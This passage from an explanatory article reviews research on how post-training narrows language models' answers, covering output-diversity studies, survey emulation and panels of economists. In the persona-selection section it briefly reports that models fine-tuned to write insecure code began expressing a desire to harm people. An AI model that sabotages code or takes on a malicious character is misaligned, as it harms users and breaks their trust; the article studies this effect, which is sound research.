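GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the mix of answers that training aims for is often narrow already, so even an algorithm that matched it perfectly would produce little variety. This challenges a common explanation, found in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to cover every kind of answer in its target, while reinforcement learning lets it concentrate on one high-scoring kind and ignore the rest.

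No program can check the answer to a contested question, so the unequal rewards would come mostly from raters, as in the other two papers. If raters have no preference between "harmful" and "safe", the rewards are equal and the model keeps whatever split it had after supervised fine-tuning, including any narrowing from that stage.

### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

The formula doesn't show which stage removes the most variety in a real assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in Olmo 3, whose developers have published its training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They compared 13 models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, fiction and conversations about contested values.

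One of the 13 models is the base model, and the others belong to three lines. *Think* models write out their reasoning before answering, and *Instruct* models answer directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The six *RL-Zero* models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt. The researchers measured variety in wording, variety in meaning, how often answers contradicted one another, and the effective number of distinct answers. The table shows the change in variety in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

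| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the narrowing in the Think line happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues think this is probably because the example answers came from only two older models. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and more of its narrowing happened later, during DPO. DPO may have narrowed Think so little because Think's answers had little variety left.

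The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, though. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62%, so the −38 in the table is a partial recovery. The two lines also used different preference data. Karouzos and colleagues therefore claim only that the pattern of loss varies with the data, and they call for direct tests. Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's variety, so broader examples seem to have affected when variety was lost more than how much was lost.

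The last stage of training does not fit the simplest version of the theory well. Olmo 3's developers used reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, which should narrow answers the most, but variety in the Think line rose slightly, possibly because the rewards were for verifiable results, so many different correct answers could earn the same reward. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their variety but were far less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

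The answers lost variety mostly in meaning. The effective number of distinct answers among 16 fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished assistants, while the variety of wording held steady or increased. A user who asks the same question several times may therefore get the same answer in different words. Telling the Think models to skip their written reasoning did not restore the variety.

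Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes, and losing those is an improvement. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety again using only correct answers. In one instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and under 10% in one of the programming tests. No one can make this correction for a contested question, because there is no answer key to separate a mistaken minority view from a reasonable one.

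Think's losses were among the largest on the conversations about contested values, at 78%, but its answers there still tended to contradict one another, whereas Instruct's did not. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several coherent points of view or simple inconsistency, and their measures don't identify which opinions went missing. They also found that on questions about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models tended to settle on the misconception.

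### Can the other answers still be elicited?

Dierking and colleagues use *default collapse* to mean the narrowing of a model's answers to neutral questions, and *steerability loss* to mean the weakening of its response to requests for another perspective. A model can have the first without the second. For example, an assistant that always answers "harmful" might still be able to explain the case for "safe" when a user asks.

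To study both, they trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. The dilemmas covered six such value dimensions, and for each dimension they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, then repeated the experiment with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1.

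Default collapse appeared after supervised fine-tuning on only a small part of the data. The models then chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had not covered. This happened even when a model had initially favored the other side. It also carried over to answers in the models' own words, though the training had used only multiple-choice questions.

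At first, the models followed instructions to answer from either side very well, but they got worse at it as training continued. Eventually they chose the trained side whichever side the instruction asked for. A weaker KL penalty made the decline steeper. The decline came later in free-form answers, and for a while some models could still argue for a position they no longer selected from a list.

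A model that ignores such an instruction might be refusing, or it might no longer be able to tell which answer fits the requested perspective. Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking the models to match each answer to its perspective. In most cases where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed at matching, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures. They then gave the most heavily trained Llama models a little extra training on matching alone. The models' success at following instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default answers stayed mostly the same.

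The quick recovery suggests that the training had made the other perspective hard to reach but had not erased it. However, the matching prompts closely resembled the instructions, so the models may just have learned a similar task. The experiment is also deliberately extreme compared with commercial post-training, which combines many goals and does not usually reward one side of a dispute on every question. The results show what one-sided training can do on questions of cultural values, which expert evidence cannot settle.

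### One character among many

A rival explanation is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which the assistant is one of many characters that a base model can simulate. On this view, answers narrow because training selects one character. Suppose the characters are the 100 toxicologists, each of whom never changes their opinion. All the variety in the base model's answers then comes from differences between the toxicologists, so selecting one would reduce the variety to zero without making any of them more certain.

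Marks and colleagues draw much of their evidence from surprising side effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. The effect largely disappeared when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This makes sense if training changes the assistant's character, because someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is not. Other researchers found a direction in the network's activations that tracks how much a model behaves like an assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters.

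This account and the β formula can predict the same amount of narrowing, so we cannot tell them apart by measuring it. Suppose one character would give each approved answer with a probability of 60%, and another with a probability of 40%. After ten such answers, the odds in favor of the first character have grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the two characters were equally likely at the start, the first now has a probability of 98%, the same as in the table for a 60% majority and a β of 0.1. The two accounts may even describe the same process, in which training amplifies small differences between characters rather than between answers.

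The two explanations differ in what should happen when a prompt calls for a different character. If post-training only selects a character, the prompt should bring back the other character's opinions. If post-training instead reduces entropy by sharpening the model's probabilities whoever is speaking, every character's answers should become more repetitive. The evidence is mixed. Early in Dierking and colleagues' training runs, the models had a one-sided default but could still speak for the other side, as expected under selection. Later they lost much of that ability, which selection alone doesn't explain. Grief-Albert and colleagues also found that assistants are worse than base models at emulating survey respondents, which is further evidence against selection alone.

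Prompts that don't involve opinions can also separate the two explanations. Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for short stories about a doctor and a close relative, and it often reused the same name for the doctor. A single human author would probably vary the names over 100 stories, so it is hard to see why selecting one character would cause the repetition. Marks and colleagues could reply that the network is playing its character badly, which is how they explain several other odd behaviors of assistants. That may be true, but it makes their account hard to refute, and they say they are unsure how complete the account is.

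A cleaner test would give a base model and its assistant version the same 100 descriptions of toxicologists and sample many answers for each. If the narrowing came only from selection, the assistant's answers would match the base model's for every toxicologist, and the combined answers would still split 60/30/10. If it came only from a loss of entropy, each toxicologist's answers would become more repetitive. The test would need toxicologists whose answers vary in the base model, because the answers of one who always says "harmful" can't become more repetitive.

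## Does the spread show in repeated answers, across models or in a stated estimate?

Much of the research that compares language models with real distributions of opinion uses surveys of the general public, because pollsters publish how thousands of people answered each question. These surveys don't measure expert opinion, but they let researchers check whether a model reproduces a known split in its repeated answers or in a stated estimate, and whether different models divide in the same way.

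### Probabilities for each option

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave each option's letter ("A", "B" and so on) as the next token, rather than sampling answers. They then compared these probabilities with the public's answers.

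They made the comparison with the *Wasserstein distance*, which accounts for the order of the options. Suppose every respondent answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale that ends in "not at all". The total variation distance is 1 whether a model always answers "a fair amount" or always answers "not at all". The Wasserstein distance is 1 for "a fair amount", which is one step away, and 3 for "not at all", which is three steps away.

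Text-davinci-003, an early post-trained model from OpenAI, typically gave a single option more than 99% of its probability, whereas people's answers varied even within one political party. On contentious topics, its answers were close to the most common views among liberals and moderates. For example, it gave a probability of over 99% to approving of Joe Biden. OpenAI's base models were closer to the public than text-davinci-003 was, but less close than any of the 60 demographic groups in the data.

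However, these probabilities reflect more than opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and shuffled the answer options. The models' answers depended heavily on the options' order and labels, and the smaller models in particular favored whichever option was labeled "A". Averaged over many orders, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. An even split is about right for the respondent's sex, but far off for whether the respondent has given birth in the past year.

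Averaging over both answer orders can hide a model's preference for an option label. Suppose a model always gives 99% to option "A". On a yes-or-no question, it gives 99% to "yes" when "yes" is option "A" and 99% to "no" when "no" is, so the average is 50/50. Both the 99% and the 50/50 come from the preference for "A" and are unrelated to the question.

The averaged answers of post-trained models varied more from question to question, but they too were closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. This may explain some of OpinionQA's findings about whose opinions the models reflect, because a model with nearly even answers will seem to agree most with groups that are themselves evenly divided. In the Pew data, these include moderates and people with low incomes, two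 of the groups that Santurkar and colleagues found the base models matched best.

Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options reordered and report that their results held. Questions about a respondent's sex or health insurance are odd to ask a language model, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same link between evenly spread answers and apparent agreement in opinion polls. OpinionQA is therefore reasonable evidence that an early post-trained model concentrated its probability on one option, but weaker evidence about whose opinions it had absorbed.

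### Simulated respondents and stated estimates

In their test of emulation, Grief-Albert and colleagues had models reply in free text rather than with answer letters, and another model matched the replies to the survey's options. They used 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. They tested three pairs of base and post-trained models under seven conditions, one for the general public and six for groups such as Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes. They collected 100 answers to each question in each condition and set the temperature of the post-trained models to 1.5 to encourage variety.

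The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey. An even split over the four options scores 0.271.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.142 |

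The post-trained models were worse at emulation in every pair and every condition. In all 21 comparisons, their answers were also further from the survey than a guess of 25% for each option. The instructions for emulating the general public had asked for answers that reflected the full range of American opinion.

The same models did much better when they stated the shares directly. The post-trained Qwen3-14B had a distance of 0.458 as a simulated respondent and 0.213 as an estimator, so it evidently had information about the split that its repeated answers did not show. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best estimates. Its distance of 0.142 means about 14% of respondents would have to change their answers for its estimate to be correct.

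This comparison between the two tasks isn't exact, because the models saw the answer options only when estimating. Pew also ran the survey years before the models' training data ended, so some estimates may repeat published results. Post-training did not always help. The post-trained Olmo 3 7B estimated the general public's answers fairly well (0.175) but did so poorly on some groups, especially the very liberal (0.387), that its average was worse than an even split.

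When emulating groups, the base models beat the even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. All three beat it for Democrats and the very liberal, but none did for Republicans or the very conservative. This is mainly because the even split's error was much larger for the groups on the left (0.325 and 0.343) than for those on the right (0.250 and 0.235), while the base models' errors varied less. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the base models beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons. Their answers often missed the exact option but were close to it on the scale.

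Grief-Albert and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced the differences between groups. With the base models, groups that were far apart in the survey tended to be far apart in the simulation, but the gaps were only about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models reproduced this pattern less well and made the gaps about twice their real size. The post-trained models' answers therefore varied too little within groups and too much between them, as one would expect if each group had been reduced to a stereotype.

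Matching replies to options adds some error to all the emulation results. The model that did the matching agreed with a member of the research team on 74% of a sample of 200, and it could not use between 13% and 21% of the base models' replies. But the main finding does not rest on this step alone, because the base versions of Qwen3 models of several sizes also did better when the researchers gave them the options and read the probabilities of the option letters.

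### One answer from each of many people

Another way to simulate a survey is to describe a different person each time and take one answer per description, so the variety comes from differences between the people rather than from chance. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) did this with the World Values Survey, using descriptions of about 60 words that covered a respondent's age, sex, country, religion and broad values. The test had 10,000 respondent-question pairs from 12 countries.

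Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers were as spread out as the human ones, and 0.5 means they were half as spread out. The table shows this ratio as the base model Llama 3.1 70B goes through the stages of Tulu 3, an openly published post-training program, and then through extra training on other questions from the same survey.

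| Version | Exact matches | Spread, all 12 countries | Spread, 5 Western countries | Spread, 7 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, trained on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

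Supervised fine-tuning removed half of the base model's spread and barely improved its accuracy. It also created a gap between Western and other countries. Training on survey answers made the model more accurate but widened this gap. The final version kept 87% of the spread in Great Britain, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Ziaei suggests that the worst-affected populations may be less well represented in the training data, but did not measure this. The gap was small or absent in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model but appeared in every other post-trained model in the study.

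The survey-trained model's 57.9% accuracy is only 5.3 percentage points above the 52.6% it would score by always giving the most common answer to each question. Giving the most common answer in each country would score 63.2%, but would show no spread within countries. Maximizing exact matches therefore pushes a model toward giving everyone in a country the same answer.

One attempt to correct this made it worse. Ziaei rewarded the Qwen model for each answer in proportion to the number of people in the same country who had given it. Always giving the most popular answer maximizes this reward, and the model's spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21. Raising the temperature of the survey-trained Tulu model from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of its answers and increased the spread from 0.50 to 0.51.

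Some loss of spread is unavoidable, because a 60-word description doesn't determine what a person thinks. Ziaei estimates that predicting the average answer of everyone who fits each description would keep only about 31% of the spread. The answers for the Western countries kept more than that, while those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less. A realistic amount of spread can also be noise. The base model's answers varied more than those of the real respondents, and their average error was larger than that of the Tulu models' answers.

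The most extreme case was a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The survey-trained model and GPT-4o both predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Most people would want an assistant to answer 1 when giving its own view, but the task here was to predict the respondents' answers.

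Ziaei had GPT-4o state the probability of every possible answer for each description, then drew one answer at random from those probabilities. This restored the missing variety on this question, but over the whole test the spread rose from 0.61 to 1.34, well above the real figure. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, the spread was twice the real one. The same error on a scientific question where experts nearly agree would be false balance.

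Ziaei's results are for only six test questions, all asked in English, so the figures for individual countries are rough.

### Do different models give different answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that users mostly won't see the spread by consulting several assistants instead of one. They collected 26,000 real requests that have many acceptable answers, and report that single models repeat themselves and that different models give very similar responses. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, which reportedly formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

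Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how the original study measured similarity. That study used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get a similarity score close to 1. It treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, partly because responses to unrelated prompts score only about 0.1. But almost any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than 0.1 because they are on the same topic.

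A fairer comparison uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72 and that 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8, compared with 61% of same-prompt pairs in the original study. The answers therefore still converge, but less than it first appeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 of the original study's responses, from 43 models. About 90% compared time to a river, and only 3% involved weaving. This contradicts the claim of two clusters, but it hardly makes the models look diverse, nor do Schaeffer and colleagues say it does. Their more important objection is that nobody had given people the same task. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so their answers might be just as repetitive. The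 researchers tried to collect a human sample, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids similarity scores by asking models for a single word. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and in 28 of the 96 categories one answer accounted for at least 80%. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that avoided the most common answer often gave the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

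For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students whom psychologists had asked for examples around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, only 31% of the students named an oak. The tasks differed somewhat, since the students listed as many examples as they could. Some of the repetition also came from individual models giving the same answer more than once, but the gap remained when Parikh gave each model one vote. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of distinct answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

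Unlike a contested question, a request to name a tree involves no evidence and has no correct answer. Models that agree on "oak" must therefore share tendencies, presumably from similar training data and methods. Those tendencies could also affect their answers to contested questions, so agreement among five models is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent toxicologists.

In other tests, though, leading models often disagree. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked five of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate 1,000 claims on a five-step scale from "true" to "false". All the models could search the web. The five did not all agree on 63% of the 997 claims that every model rated. Disagreement was most common on health claims (75%).

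Jordanov is the chief executive of Lenz, the fact-checking company whose users submitted the claims, and Lenz stands to benefit if people conclude that one assistant's verdict isn't enough. The study's headline figure also uses a strict standard for agreement, since one "mostly true" verdict alongside four "true" verdicts counts as a disagreement. On 77% of the claims, all five verdicts were the same or one step apart. At least one model answered "true" and another "false" on only 34 claims, about 3%. The ten possible pairs of models gave matching verdicts about 64% of the time on average.

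Some of this disagreement may not reflect differences between the models. Each model rated each claim only once, so the study can't show how often a model's rating would change if it were asked again. The models may also have found different web pages. The study has no human comparison either, and professional fact-checkers might well differ over what counts as "mostly true".

The models' confidence is more worrying than their disagreement. They rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers. A user who asks one assistant about a claim on which the five models disagree will therefore often get a confident answer, with no sign that another assistant would answer differently.

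These results are compatible with Parikh's, because models can strongly favor the same answer when any answer is acceptable and still differ on whether a claim is "true" or "mostly true". Disagreement between assistants would be valuable to users if it occurred on the questions that divide experts. Jordanov and colleagues had no expert verdicts to compare with, so their study cannot show whether it does.

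### From the public to experts

Some of these findings should carry over to expert opinion because they are more about the models than the people surveyed. Asking an assistant the same question 100 times, even at a high temperature, is a poor way to measure the spread of opinion in a population, and asking several assistants is not much like consulting several independent people.

The accuracy of the estimates is less likely to carry over to expert groups. Pollsters regularly ask Americans about economic inequality, and news organizations report the results. Few fields survey their own members, so a model asked what share of toxicologists consider a chemical harmful may have to infer the answer from the literature, where the most prolific authors are overrepresented. Claude Opus 4.6's distance could therefore be above 0.142 for most expert groups, though it could be below that for a field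 with one famous survey that the model has memorized.

Emulation has a different problem, which is that "I am a toxicologist" doesn't help predict which side a person takes in a dispute within toxicology, whereas "I am a Republican" does help predict a person's views on taxes. The closest equivalent in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study is the general public, for which the base models received no description. Their distances for that group were 0.236 to 0.253, compared with 0.251 for an even split. They did much better on the Wasserstein distance, but that advantage comes from the order of the options. For a question with only two answers, such as whether a chemical is harmful, the two distances are identical.

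Comparing a model's answers with a poll can show only whether they match what people think. If an assistant calls a chemical "harmful" every time, the comparison can't show whether that answer is correct.

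## How do models compare with divided panels of economists and philosophers?

Economics, philosophy and AI research are among the few fields that poll their own members. In 2026, one team asked 15 models to judge propositions that panels of economists had already voted on. Another team had models answer a philosophy survey in the role of each of 277 individual philosophers.

### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

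The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets polls prominent academic economists on subjects such as trade, taxes and financial regulation. Each economist responds to a proposition on a five-step scale, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rates their confidence from 1 to 10. They can also abstain. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) collected 45,983 responses from 179 economists to 885 propositions, published between November 2011 and January 2026.

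They gave the same propositions to three models each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it for one of the five answers, one or two sentences of reasoning and a confidence rating. The table gives the percentage of responses in each category and includes two models at opposite extremes.

| Answer | Economists, all responses | Economists, without abstentions | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4.1 |
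|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1 | 16.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Agree | 33.3 | 40.6 | 59.9 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
| Uncertain | 21.0 | 25.6 | 12.5 | 32.9 | 0.7 |
| Disagree | 11.6 | 14.1 | 24.8 | 15.9 | 43.7 |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9 | – | – | – | – |

Gürdal and Torul note that the models chose "agree" nearly twice as often as the economists did. But the prompt gave the models no way to abstain, so it is fairer to exclude the economists' abstentions, which narrows the gap to 59.9% against 40.6%. If we also count "strongly agree", the models endorsed 60.0% of the propositions and the economists 56.5%. The two groups differed more on the other answers. On average, the models answered "uncertain" half as often as the economists and rejected propositions more often (27.5% against 17.9%). However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered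 "uncertain" more often than the economists did, while Grok 4.1 almost never did.

These totals also pool all the propositions, so we can learn little from them about the spread on any one. Suppose the economists split 40% "agree", 30% "uncertain" and 30% "disagree" on every proposition. A model that always gave the most common answer would then "agree" 100% of the time, even with no bias towards agreeing. This could explain some of the excess of "agree" in the table, and some of the shortage of "strongly agree", which Gürdal and Torul attribute to post-training.

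The study also could not detect a spread in repeated answers, because each model answered each proposition only once, with greedy decoding (a temperature of 0). A model that gave "agree" a probability of 51% and another that gave it 99% would both answer "agree". The economists' disagreement could still appear in the models' stated confidence or in differences between the models.

### What counts as an error

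In this study, a model's answer counts as accurate if it matches the economists' most common vote. Accuracy ranged from 45.2% for Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. All but one of the models were within one step of the most common vote at least 85% of the time.

The economists matched the most common vote only 52.4% of the time, which is the average share who cast it. A model that reproduced the panel perfectly, by drawing each answer at random from the economists' votes, would therefore also score about 52% and rank below 13 of the 15 models. The measure gives higher scores for reporting the most popular view than for reproducing the spread.

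The economists' most common answer is also a poor guide to truth. If 40% of economists agree with a proposition and 35% are uncertain, a model is scored as right for answering "agree" and wrong for answering "uncertain", although the evidence may favor neither. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge this problem and ask readers to interpret all their results with it in mind.

One of Gürdal and Torul's main findings is that models do worse on contested propositions. They measured error as the average distance, in steps on the scale, between the 15 models' answers and the economists' most common vote. They then regressed this error on the year of the poll, the standard deviation of the economists' votes, and the share of economists who were uncertain. An increase of one step in the standard deviation went with 0.43 steps more error, and an increase of 10 percentage points in the uncertain share went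 with another 0.08 steps. Error had seemed to rise slightly in recent years, but about 74% of that trend disappeared once the regression included disagreement and uncertainty. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models fail on contested propositions rather than on recent ones.

This result follows partly from how error is measured. When votes are widely spread, anyone who isn't copying the most common vote will tend to be further from it, including another economist. The regression has no human comparison, so it doesn't show how much further another economist would be. Disagreement, uncertainty and year together also explain less than 9% of the variation in the models' error. The regression does show that models are less likely to match the most common vote when economists are divided, but this doesn't mean they are wrong more often.

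A model may also match the panel because its training data included the results, which the Clark Center publishes online. Gürdal and Torul tested this by comparing errors on propositions from just before and just after the end of each model's training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.21 steps at the cutoff, while Claude 3 Haiku's showed no clear change. Both models are old, and too few propositions came after the newer models' cutoffs to repeat the test on them. Memorized poll results could therefore explain some of the newer models' accuracy too.

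### Confidence when economists divide

The models' average confidence was 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.78 for the economists. Gürdal and Torul treat five models as flagships, one from each company. Of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least confident (6.49) and Grok 4.1 the most confident (8.41).

High average confidence would be less of a problem if confidence fell sharply on the propositions that divide economists. Gürdal and Torul put confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and regressed it on the standard deviation of the economists' votes. The slope was −0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.07 for Grok 4.1. If the standard deviation rises by half a step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowers its confidence by about 1.3 points out of 10 and Grok 4.1 by about 0.4. All the flagship models had negative slopes, so they were at least slightly less confident where economists disagreed more. The study gives no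 slope for the economists, so it is hard to say how large a drop would be appropriate.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 also answered "uncertain" more often when the economists were more divided. Grok 4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely gave that answer, however much the economists disagreed.

Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower expected calibration error than the economists. The economists' error was 0.218, compared with 0.061 for GPT-5.2, the best model, and 0.391 for Grok 4.1, the worst. Gürdal and Torul attribute the models' lower error to settled propositions, which dominate the average. They say models are well calibrated on these but badly calibrated on contested ones. However, they don't report the error separately for settled and contested propositions, and the way the economists used the confidence scale could account for much of the result.

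The economists used nearly the whole ten-point confidence scale, with an entropy of 3.17 bits out of a possible 3.32, while no model exceeded 2.50. This spread can raise calibration error, which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy without letting overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. A group that used all ten levels equally often and matched the most common vote 52.4% of the time at every level would be overconfident at 10 and underconfident at 1. Its calibration error would be 0.25, close to the economists' actual figure. A model that always gave a confidence of 6 and matched the most common vote 60% of the time would have an error of zero, even though its confidence would carry no information about which answers match. Models that stay near one or two numbers can score well in the same way.

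The economists were also rating their confidence in their own views, not predicting the panel's vote. An economist who rejects the majority's position with a confidence of 10 counts as badly miscalibrated, even if later evidence proves them right. Such cases seem to be common, because the most confident economists matched the plurality less often than the moderately confident ones. The 0.218 is therefore not evidence that economists judge evidence worse than language models.

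A more useful test is whether a model is more confident in the answers that match. For every model, the gap in confidence between matching and non-matching answers was small, at most 0.57 points out of 10. On the third of propositions that divided economists most, an extra point of confidence went with a rise in the chance of a match of 16.5 percentage points for Grok 4 and 7.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Perfect calibration would give a rise of 10. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the chance of a match barely changed with confidence.

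### Inferring conviction from a model's reasoning

Gürdal and Torul suspected that the five-step scale obscured how strongly the models lean, so they also scored the models' written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five sample justifications for each proposition, one for each answer on the scale. A program then scored how similar each model's justification was to each sample. It divided these scores by 0.01 and converted them into probabilities, which sharpens the differences between them as a temperature of 0.01 would for a model's token scores.

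With such a small divisor, slight differences in similarity have large effects. Suppose a model's justification has a similarity of 0.81 with the sample for "agree", 0.80 with "strongly agree", 0.78 with "uncertain", 0.77 with "disagree" and 0.76 with "strongly disagree". The method gives "agree" 69%, "strongly agree" 25% and the other three about 5% together. If the similarity with "strongly agree" were 0.02 higher, that answer would lead with 72%.

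Averaged over all models and propositions, the method assigned 22.3% to "strongly agree", 24.2% to "agree", 18.7% to "uncertain", 20.9% to "disagree" and 13.9% to "strongly disagree". Gürdal and Torul read this as evidence that the models have strong convictions that do not show in their votes. But these shares are not far from 20% each, which would also be the result if the method barely distinguished between the five justifications. The average could also be nearly even because models lean strongly in different directions on different propositions. Each model's average position on this measure, rounded to the nearest answer, matched the economists' most common vote only 28.5% to 38.3% of the time. The models' actual votes matched it much more often, as one would expect if the measure is noisy.

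There are other reasons for caution. Texts on the same topic tend to score as similar whatever they argue, as the dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind" showed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the samples and was one of the models tested, a circularity that Gürdal and Torul acknowledge. The models had to vote before giving their reasoning, so the reasoning may defend the vote rather than have led to it. Nobody applied the method to economists' own writing to see whether a person who votes "agree" would also be scored as partly "strongly agree". The researchers report that moderate changes to the 0.01 did not alter their main results, but this does not address these other problems.

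The models lean toward different groups of economists depending on whether their votes or their reasoning is compared. "Freshwater" economists, here those at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, tend to favor markets, while "saltwater" economists, at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, tend to be more open to government intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.6's votes were 3.8 percentage points more likely to match those of a freshwater economist than those of an economist in neither group, and 1.9 points more likely to match those of a saltwater economist. When Gürdal and Torul scored the reasoning, 14 of the 15 models were closer to Daron Acemoglu of MIT than to John Cochrane of Hoover on the propositions that divided the two. However, the comparison used versions of both men's views that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had simulated.

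Abstentions may also have skewed the result for votes. The regression used all 45,983 responses, which appear to include abstentions, and an economist who abstains can't match any model. A group whose members abstain less often would therefore seem to agree more with the models. The effects are also small, and the other measure relies on a simulated benchmark, so neither result is strong evidence of which school the models favor.

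### Would 15 models disagree like 15 economists?

Models disagree with each other less often than economists do, so collecting a single verdict from each model would understate the economists' split. Gürdal and Torul compared every pair of models and every pair of economists who had responded to at least 100 of the same propositions. Two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time on average, and two economists 39.1%. On the one-third of propositions that most divided economists, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Models from different companies agreed almost as often (69.2%) as models from the same company (70.8%).

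Some of this gap comes from how the models used the scale. Two economists who answered at random, with the frequencies in the table above, would agree 28% of the time. Two models would agree 44% of the time, because so many of their answers are "agree" and so few are "strongly agree". About half of the 30-point gap could therefore exist even if the models had no shared views about particular propositions. The rest is harder to explain this way, because the models also tend to agree about which propositions deserve more support. The correlation between two models' votes averaged 0.65, compared with 0.37 for two economists.

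A user who asks several assistants about a disputed economic policy is therefore likely to see less disagreement than one who asks the same number of economists. The models still gave different answers in nearly four out of ten pairs on the most contested propositions, about as often as the fact-checking models in Jordanov and colleagues' study.

### Answering as 277 philosophers

The economists' study tested how models answer in the role of one unnamed expert. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) instead tested whether a model can reproduce a profession's disagreements by simulating its members one at a time.

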